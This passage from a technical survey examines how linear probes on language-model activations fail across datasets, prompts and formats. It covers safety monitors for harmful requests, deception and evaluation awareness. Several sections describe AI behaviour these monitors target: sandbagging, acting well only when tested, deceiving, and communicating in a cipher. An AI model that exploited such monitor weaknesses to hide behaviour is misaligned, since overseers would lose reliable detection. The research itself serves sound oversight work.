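The clearest evidence of how offsets between datasets affect a probe comes from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit of detectors for regulatory compliance. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used 20 domains from one benchmark, including data protection, health privacy, financial regulation and the content policies of online platforms. Each case pairs a rule with a scenario that complies with it or violates it. For each domain, they computed a difference-in-means direction from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's last-token activations, and chose the layer and threshold on separate data. They then tested each domain's probe on every other domain, for a total of 380 combinations.

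| Measure | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 in all 380 combinations |
| False positives with a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| Accuracy with a threshold midway between the class means | 0.903 | 0.880 on average, but 0.556 in the worst cases |

The direction transferred almost perfectly, but in about one combination in twenty the probe wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the compliant cases. Average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, so the averages don't show that the threshold sometimes failed to transfer. Some of the spread is probably noise, since the smallest domain had only 16 test pairs. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at 210 combinations that are less sensitive to small samples.

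An offset between domains would produce this pattern. It does not change the ranking within each domain, but a threshold chosen on domain A is off by w·s_B − w·s_A on domain B, where s_A and s_B are the two domains' offsets.

A small offset could produce these errors. Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.952 then puts the class means 2.35 standard deviations apart, and a threshold for 5% false positives lies 1.64 standard deviations above the negative mean. Raising every score by one standard deviation, less than half the distance between the classes, increases the false positive rate from 5% to 26%. A shift of only 0.17 standard deviations produces the median rate of 7%. These numbers are rough because the two classes in the audit had unequal spreads, and a change in spread between domains could also cause some of the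 same errors.

A single AUROC computed over both domains would barely reveal the offset between them. If two equally large domains differ by one standard deviation, the AUROC falls only from 0.952 to about 0.93. False-positive rates for each domain, at a fixed threshold, show the offset much more clearly.

When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case, AUROC was 0.955, so the probe can't have been comparing scenarios with rules. It seems to detect that a scenario sounds like a violation, which would be similar in all 20 domains and could explain the high AUROC across them. The domains also share one benchmark and one template. In a harder test, the researchers computed a direction from ten of 11 datasets and applied it to the one left out. Mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as a classifier based on word counts. A direction computed only from compliance data scored 0.55 on safety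 data, and the reverse scored 0.48, both close to chance.

Thresholds also fail in other kinds of detector. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for detecting malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) applied linear safety scores to a different pool of images without changing their thresholds, and false-positive rates reached 0.59 to 0.63.

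An even larger offset separates text from images in models that generate both. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found a clear gap between text and image activations in three such models. They computed directions for concepts such as happy versus sad by subtracting activations within pairs of texts, and separately within pairs of images. Both items in a pair share the same offset, so it cancels. For many concepts the text and image directions were similar, and either could steer the other medium. In UniAR, the model where this worked best, text directions were 84% as effective as image directions at steering images, and image directions were 74% as effective as text directions at steering text. Directions for left versus right mostly failed to transfer. Steering changes what the model generates, so successful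 transfer is stronger evidence for a shared direction than a similar ranking of scores would be.

A new version of a model can also introduce an offset. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 had written) and the other the developer's own chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" for both a computer process and a person. On XSTest, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 in the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 in the chat models.

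The thresholds did much worse. Tsatsos tested the probes on a second collection, OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and benign requests that sound harmful. At the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. AUROC on these prompts changed by at most 0.042 between base and distilled models, so most of the extra false alarms probably came from a shift in the scores.

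Changing the dataset had a larger effect than changing the model. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the toxic prompts scored lower. An offset is only part of the cause. The base models' AUROC also fell, from 0.878–0.931 on XSTest to 0.669–0.840 on OR-Bench, so there would have been more errors even with the best possible threshold.

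### When the ranking transfers

In Tsatsos's results, distillation turned the difference-in-means direction by 30° to 35°, but the old probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. If the activations in each class formed a round cloud, a probe would keep a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86% here. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%. A probe's scores change only when activations move along its weight vector w, so any part of the rotation perpendicular to w leaves them unchanged.

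The ordinary angle between two directions also doesn't account for how much the data varies along each coordinate. The probes u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1) are 45° apart (cosine 0.71). But if the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, the probes give almost the same scores, because the second coordinate hardly changes.

A measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account:

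uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the new dataset's activations, with both classes pooled. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset, which is 0.995 in the example. Covariances do not depend on the mean, so an offset shared by the whole dataset does not change the correlation.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well this measure tracks a probe's AUROC on new data. They trained logistic-regression probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then applied each probe to other datasets in the same group and measured its similarity to a reference probe trained on the new dataset. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in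 every condition, compared with 6% to 72% for the ordinary cosine.

The Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC are related because both depend on the separation s, which is the distance between the class means of the old probe's scores on the new data, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the classes are also equal in size and the reference probe separates them very well, the cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Separations of 1, 2 and 3 give cosines of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83 and AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Both level off as s grows, so one is nearly a linear function of the other.

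The rule has limits relevant to the probes in this section. When Ying and colleagues used difference-in-means directions instead of logistic regression, the explained variation fell to 79%. In simulations it fell to 84% when class sizes varied and to 67% when the classes were poorly separated. Training the reference probe also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe transferred than for predicting whether it will.

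A probe that ranks examples well on one dataset may rank them poorly on another. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for risky requests had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Choosing a new threshold on labelled matched pairs still left an error of 0.229 to 0.329. Shifting every score by the same amount can't lower AUROC, so the probes must have relied largely on differences that the matched pairs lacked.

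### Centring each dataset on its own mean

The usual way to correct an offset is to subtract each dataset's mean from its activations. This needs no labels and removes the offset exactly, but it also removes something else if the classes differ in size.

Let p be the share of positives in the new dataset. Its mean is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, while the point midway between the classes is (μ₊ + μ₋)/2. The difference between them is

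(p − 0.5)(μ₊ − μ₋)

so the centre misses the midpoint by (p − 0.5) times the distance between the classes. The error is zero for equal classes.

With p = 0.9, the centre is past the midpoint by 0.4 of the distance between the class means, so it is only 0.1 of that distance from the mean of the positives. The next table shows the effect on a probe as good as the compliance detectors, again assuming bell-shaped scores with class means 2.35 standard deviations apart.

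| Threshold, when 90% of cases are positive | Distance from midpoint, in standard deviations | Positives caught | Negatives wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the dataset's mean | +0.94 | 59% | 2% | 63% |
| At the midpoint | 0 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Best for accuracy | −0.93 | 98% | 40% | 94% |

The best threshold for accuracy moves down because most cases are positive. Centring moves the threshold up by almost the same amount. The probe is then less accurate than labelling every case positive, which would be right 90% of the time.

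*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves the general version for bell-shaped scores. If only the class proportions have changed, moving the threshold to the new mean is always worse than leaving it alone. The paper also constructs two cases with the same new mean, so the mean of unlabelled data can't distinguish them. Recentring is the right correction in the first case, where every score has shifted, but it moves the threshold the wrong way in the second, where only the proportions have changed.

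Centring therefore helps only when it misplaces the threshold by less than leaving it alone would. An unadjusted threshold is off by the size of the offset, and a centred one is off by (p − 0.5) times the distance between the classes. If errors in both classes count equally, centring the compliance detectors helps with an offset of one standard deviation when positives make up between about 8% and 92% of the new data. For the typical offset of 0.17 standard deviations, the range is only 43% to 57%.

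Safety monitors usually fall far outside both ranges. If 1% of conversations are harmful, the mean of all conversations is almost the same as the mean of the harmless ones, so a centred probe with its threshold at zero would flag about 49% of harmless conversations. An operator who knows that harmful conversations are rare can still use the mean as a good estimate of where the harmless scores now lie, and place the threshold at the same distance above it as in the training data.

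Recentring can still work well on test sets. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) applied it to the safety judgements of 14 models that process images and text, by moving each model's threshold to the mean score of the batch. The scores came from the models' outputs, not from probes. Averaged over five benchmarks, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) rose by 2.01 percentage points. With a sixth benchmark included, 43 combinations of model and benchmark had an AUROC above 0.70, and recentring lowered balanced accuracy by more than one point in only three of them. Larger losses occurred mostly at lower AUROC.

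A few labelled examples can replace the assumption about class sizes. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. It kept the probe direction fixed and refitted only the threshold, using eight labelled videos from the new dataset. In seven test conditions where only 13% to 29% of cases were positive, the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one, and refitting closed 93% of that gap.

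Even after that recovery, the probes did little better than always answering "not ready", which is right 71% to 87% of the time because there are so few positives. The best possible threshold beat that answer by at most 2.8 points. The probes had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76 in these conditions, so they could still help to decide which videos to examine further, but their ranking was too weak for any threshold to give accurate yes-or-no answers.

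## Experiments that change the wording or format and hold the content fixed

Centring can't separate a concept from a format that always accompanies it, so researchers have to change the data. They can write the same content in several formats, or put both classes into one format, then check whether the probe's direction or ranking changes.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early probing method with a built-in correction for such an offset. It looks for a truth direction without labels. Researchers write two versions of each example. For instance, the same film review might be followed by a claim that its sentiment is positive in one version and negative in the other. One version must be true and the other false, but the researchers don't need to know which.

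A linear probe converts the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give the loss that training minimises over all pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time, because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The best constant answer is 0.4, with a loss of 0.2.

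A probe can reach a loss of zero without detecting truth, by giving 1 to every "positive" ending and 0 to every "negative" one. To see why, write the two activations as

h⁺ = g + e + tk

h⁻ = g − e − tk

where g is what the two versions share, e is the effect of the ending, and k is the truth direction. The number t is +1 if the "positive" version is true and −1 if it is false. Both e and tk have opposite signs in the two versions, so a probe can use either one. The ending is probably easier to detect, because its effect is the same in every pair.

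Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of all the "positive" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "negative" versions. This removes e. It keeps the information about truth when the reviews are balanced, because each ending then occurs equally often with true and false claims, and the tk terms average to zero. If every review were positive, t would be the same throughout and subtracting the mean would remove truth too.

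### What centring leaves behind

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found that CCS can still learn the wrong feature after this correction. They added one random word, such as "banana", to half of the pairs and another, such as "shed", to the rest. Both versions in a pair got the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would give them equal probabilities and do badly on the loss. But CCS often found probes whose final answers depended on the word.

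Laurito and colleagues explain this by assuming that the network also represents combinations of features, such as whether the ending and the word go together in a particular way. The next table gives the values of four features in the "positive" and then the "negative" version of each pair.

| Review and added word | Ending | Truth | Word | Ending × word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, banana | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 |
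| positive, shed | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| negative, banana | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| negative, shed | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Mean, which centring subtracts** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Low loss possible after centring** | no | yes | no | yes |

Multiplying the ending by the word gives a feature with opposite values within each pair. Its mean is zero in each group, so centring does not change it. A probe that uses this feature classifies the "positive" version as true for every banana pair and false for every shed pair.

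Truth has the same structure, since it is the ending multiplied by the sentiment of the review. The loss can't distinguish the two products, so the probe learns whichever varies more in the activations.

To remove the unwanted product, ending × word, Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair, sort the averages into clusters, and centre each cluster separately. Averaging cancels the ending and truth but keeps the added word, so the clusters tend to separate banana from shed. Within the banana cluster, the product is the same for every "positive" version, so centring removes it. On film reviews with random words in Mistral-7B, this method raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, while logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.94.

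The correction could also remove the information about truth. The average of a pair still contains the review's sentiment, so centring the clusters would have this effect if they separated positive reviews from negative ones. The failure of CCS may also depend on the data. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it in any of three models when they repeated another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, which used encyclopaedia entries.

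### Random probes and twenty directions

Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tested how much CCS improves on what almost any direction can achieve. The experiments used the models UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate.

Probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because of the scoring rule. Swapping all of a probe's answers doesn't change its CCS loss, so researchers reverse the answers of any probe that scores below 50%. After this reversal, no random probe can score below 50%, so their average must be above 50%. One of the CCS authors replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

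Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%. So good accuracy doesn't show that a particular direction is the model's representation of truth. The CCS author agreed, but asked whether the 20 probes sort statements the same way, in which case the choice between them might not matter.

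These directions need not be 20 separate representations. When Roger removed the difference in means between true and false statements, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Each of the perpendicular directions probably contained a small part of that difference, which is enough for a probe to classify statements accurately when the noise along that direction is also small.

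Another experiment changed only the end of the text. Adding "That's right!" or a request for a mark after each answer made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, though adding a full stop did not. Logistic regression was unaffected, so the information was still in that layer. The added text also reduced CCS's accuracy less eight layers earlier, perhaps because the last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next token, which the added text changes.

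### One concept in 36 wordings

The most detailed experiment on wording concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaved well only in tests would make the tests uninformative. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that linear probes could extract this awareness from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It also used probes to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

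Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that probe scores rise with model size across 15 models, while Manek (2026) found the opposite trend across 11. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, obtained both trends in a single experiment by changing the prompt.

The usual direction is the difference in means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. Researchers test it on a separate set of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 in any layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.7.

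Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, and combined each with the same task text. Pairing each evaluation description with each ordinary-use description gave 36 directions per model. The next table shows the scores for three of these directions in four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same evaluation description, a trial that an oversight team is monitoring.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
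|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between awareness score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The smallest model scored highest under 11 pairs and the largest under 14. A researcher who tried only one pair could have concluded that awareness increases with model size, decreases with it or is unrelated to it.

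Correlations over four models are very noisy, and random slopes would often include both signs too. Noël therefore split the test prompts in half and calculated the 36 slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for the smaller samples, so most of the variation did not come from the choice of test prompts. But both halves used the same four models, so this check can't show that a wording would produce the same trend in other models.

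Results varied about as widely in two other model families, from −0.622 to +0.999 over six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 over four sizes of OLMo-2. Positive slopes were more common in these families, at 67% of pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2.

The wording matters so much because Noël's task text is identical on both sides and cancels, leaving a direction that is almost entirely the offset between the two descriptions. That offset includes whatever the model represents about being tested, along with every other difference between the descriptions, such as tone and subject.

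The measured directions fit this account. Two directions calculated from the same pair of descriptions on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. A direction calculated on a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the one calculated on the full set of tasks. Directions from different pairs of descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. Using more tasks would therefore make the direction more precise but no less dependent on the wording.

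Averaging activations over all tokens might have given too much weight to the description's tokens. Noël repeated the comparison with the last token alone, and the cosine between different pairs was still only 0.3520.

The descriptions differ in meaning as well as wording, which makes the low cosine less surprising. A monitored trial and a public leaderboard are different kinds of evaluation, and a model could reasonably represent them differently. About 27% of the variance was common to all 36 directions, so averaging over many descriptions may bring out a shared component.

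### How many wordings a comparison needs

Noël also calculated how reliably the scores rank models. Let M be the variance between the models' average scores, W the variance from wordings ranking the models differently, I the variance from test items ranking them differently, and R the rest. With k wordings and n samples of items,

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/kn)

A value of 1 means new wordings and items would rank the models the same way, and 0 means the ranking gives no information about the models. Adding items reduces I/n but leaves W/k unchanged. In the Qwen2.5 models, W was 13.4 times as large as I.

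With one wording and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If these four models differ as little as their averages suggest, no number of wordings would raise reliability to 0.80, a common standard. If they differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough.

These figures are rough because they rest on only four models and on descriptions Noël chose. The reliability of a single wording was also low in the other two model families, but the estimates across all three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263.

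Noël tried 12 implementations that all fitted the published description, and the choice between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single source. During the project, a change to a file's line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

### A direction without content

The test prompts are also confounded by format. The "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" examples are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for testing and "write" and "message" for deployment. A direction could therefore score well by responding to the format. The word counter's score doesn't show that it is a better detector than the probes, because it learned from labelled examples of this test set and they did not.

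To find out how much of a score requires any information about evaluation, Noël built content-free directions. These follow the same recipe as the real direction but with scrambled labels. Manek's direction is the average difference between activations in 204 pairs, which contain the same question with a different answer letter. Noël reversed the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

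d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in pair i and each sᵢ is +1 or −1. The random signs remove any consistent meaning from the direction, but keep the same data, layers and scoring rule.

Content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

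Random directions can score high because the two classes differ in so many ways. If the class means are a distance D apart and the total variance within a class is V, a random direction separates the classes by roughly D/√V standard deviations. Noël used this to predict an average AUROC of 0.570 in a single layer and measured 0.599. The scoring rule then takes the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignores the sign, so the final score is much higher than a typical layer's.

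A content-free score close to the published one doesn't prove that the real direction carries no information, because the spread of the random scores also matters. Noël counted a result as clear only if it was at least two standard deviations above the random average. One of the four models passed in one prompt format and two others passed in the other, but none passed in both. Manek's published code contains both formats but doesn't record which one produced the paper's results.

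The finding by Chaudhary and colleagues held up better. Choosing the best of many layers inflates every score, possibly more in larger models, which have more layers. When Noël subtracted an estimate of this effect, the correlation with model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël did not apply the comparison with content-free directions here because it would have required new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The choice of layer therefore doesn't explain the trend, though wording still could.

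These experiments show that a score from a single wording is a poor way to compare models, and that a probe that flags a prompt as a test may be responding to its format. Searches for sandbagging that rely on such a probe have the same weakness. None of these experiments tests whether models can recognise an evaluation.

### Removing format from the activations

Another approach is to subtract the effect of the format from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 deductive problems, 250 inductive problems and 250 abductive problems (finding the best explanation), each set from a different benchmark. A linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

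Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that the probe had detected only format.

The result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the effect of the benchmark also removed the difference between the class means. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine information and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

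One of their other tests partly does so by keeping only the two benchmarks with four answer options. The probe was still almost perfectly accurate, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject and style, and the probe could have used any of these.

They also steered the model along the difference between class means, using at most 15 problems it had previously got wrong. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when steered along random directions. The difference is about one problem, which is too small to show whether the direction has a specific effect. Probing different kinds of reasoning within one benchmark would be a better test, because the format could stay the same while the label changed.

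### Removing harmful content but keeping the phrasing

Researchers can change the meaning of a text and keep its format. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on test examples from the same datasets. The researchers then used GPT-4o to make the malicious requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread.

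The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased these versions, keeping their harmless meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned to detect a style of request that was common in the malicious datasets and rare in the ordinary ones.

Such a style can act much like a template's offset, since it shifts many of the malicious examples in a similar way. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. These words differ from question to question, so unlike a shared style, they produce no single shift that centring could remove.

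All the examples in the test with harmless versions belong to one class, so accuracy depends on the threshold. The probes could have given the original bomb question a higher score than the bread question and still flagged both. An AUROC for originals against harmless versions would show whether the probes were sensitive to the harm at all.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far worse than chance, which means the probes ranked most benign prompts above most malicious ones. Their scores still carried information about the classes, and reversing them would have given an AUROC above 0.90. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, so the edit must have affected the two classes differently, for instance by removing more from the malicious prompts. The result may therefore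 partly reflect the editing method.

Evidence also suggests that probes use more than the visible characters. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes often misclassified harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. Yet probes trained on a base model still reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% after researchers fine-tuned the model to communicate in a cipher. The enciphered text does not contain the original keywords, but the model may have decoded them internally, so the probes could still have been detecting words rather than intent.

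### Lie detectors and the system prompt

Anyone testing a lie detector must decide what counts as a lie. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) applied existing deception probes to sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers, translations of deceptive lines, and characters such as a medieval peasant. It labelled all of these honest, because nobody was trying to deceive, and found that the probes often produced many false alarms.

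Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made the opposite choice and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its usual assistant, even when the model was playing a character. A probe that flags a medieval character's false beliefs as lies is therefore correct under their definition but wrong under the other study's. The researchers in both studies agree that a detector should not depend on how the prompt is set up.

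Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer yes-or-no factual questions, first as an assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The true answers all followed the assistant prompt and the false ones a character prompt, so the system prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. They also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that any offset from the system prompt is the same in both classes and can't affect how a probe ranks the answers.

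They added three tests in which another property runs against truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, without telling the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the correct answer breaks it.

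The table shows AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for a new probe and seven probes that follow earlier recipes.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: facts, including correct answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
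| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| One yes/no pair about being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
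| One yes/no pair about being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The first two columns of results help separate a constant shift from other problems. If a probe relied only on the offset from the system prompt, its AUROC should fall to about 0.5 under a shared prompt. The probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest came fairly close, at 0.438.

The "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.328, so it ranked most false answers as more truthful than true ones. Losing a constant can't reverse a ranking. Some difference between the answers must have raised the scores of false answers relative to true ones. Likelihood and compliance are both candidates, since the false answer is more natural for the character and follows the system prompt. Compliance seems to be a widespread problem. Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on that test except the last one in the table, which ranked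 answers backwards in some of the other tests.

Another weakness of the two probes from a single yes/no pair is that their direction, one activation minus another, contains the full difference between the words "yes" and "no". CCS removes that difference by centring over many pairs, which can't be done with only one.

### Training data that breaks the link

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, and its main innovation is the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues used simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols in three formats, two of which were plain statements and negated statements. In the third, the system prompt told the model to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, and the researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answer as replies. The wrong answer complied better with the prompt and was far more probable than the right one, and the two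 together had over 99% of the probability. The researchers still labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct.

Its perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are not very surprising, because its training data included examples in which both properties conflict with truth. The results on characters are stronger evidence, because the probe's training data contained no role-play. Its AUROC was at least 0.900 in all three models, with separate and shared prompts.

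A probe that does well on several tests may still depend on a property that nobody has tested. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character prompt. Some other property must have caused its errors there.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies a similar idea to sycophancy. A user makes a true or false claim, and the assistant gives the same reply either way, such as "Yes, that's right." Every fact appears in all ten formats, with a true and a false version in each, so neither the reply nor the format predicts the label. A probe that detected only agreement would score at chance, unlike on Bajwa and Poesio's data.

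The label still coincides with whether the user's claim is false, so a probe could do well by detecting false claims, even if it picks up nothing about how the assistant responds to them. Adding false claims that the assistant corrects would separate the two, but the wording of the replies, which the design holds constant, would then have to change.

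## Baselines and control tasks for a probe's score

Writing new prompts takes work, and researchers often have only a fixed set of activations and one score, such as an accuracy of 97%. To judge that score, they need to know what a probe would score without the concept. They can estimate this by changing the labels, the activations or the data split. The best-known of these controls were designed to catch probes that memorise, and they do not detect an offset.

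### Control tasks and selectivity

A classifier with enough weights can learn almost any labels, including meaningless ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this ability. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

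Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 points |

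The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the neural networks could have got most of that accuracy by memorising words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help with both the real task and the control task.

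Critics have questioned what the control task measures. A real tagger has to use context, because "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task gives "love" the same tag every time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by this measure, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. High control accuracy can come from activations that make words easy to identify, as well as from a powerful probe.

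Label permutation is a simpler control. Researchers shuffle the labels across all the examples, train a new probe, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Comparing the probe's score with scores from shuffled labels shows whether chance could explain it. The comparison also accounts for the advantage of picking the best of many layers, provided that the layer is chosen again for each shuffle. If the scores from shuffled labels average well above chance, test data has probably leaked into training.

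### Why scrambled labels miss an offset

Scrambling the labels breaks every link between labels and activations, including any link through a template, so high selectivity doesn't show which link the probe used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself.

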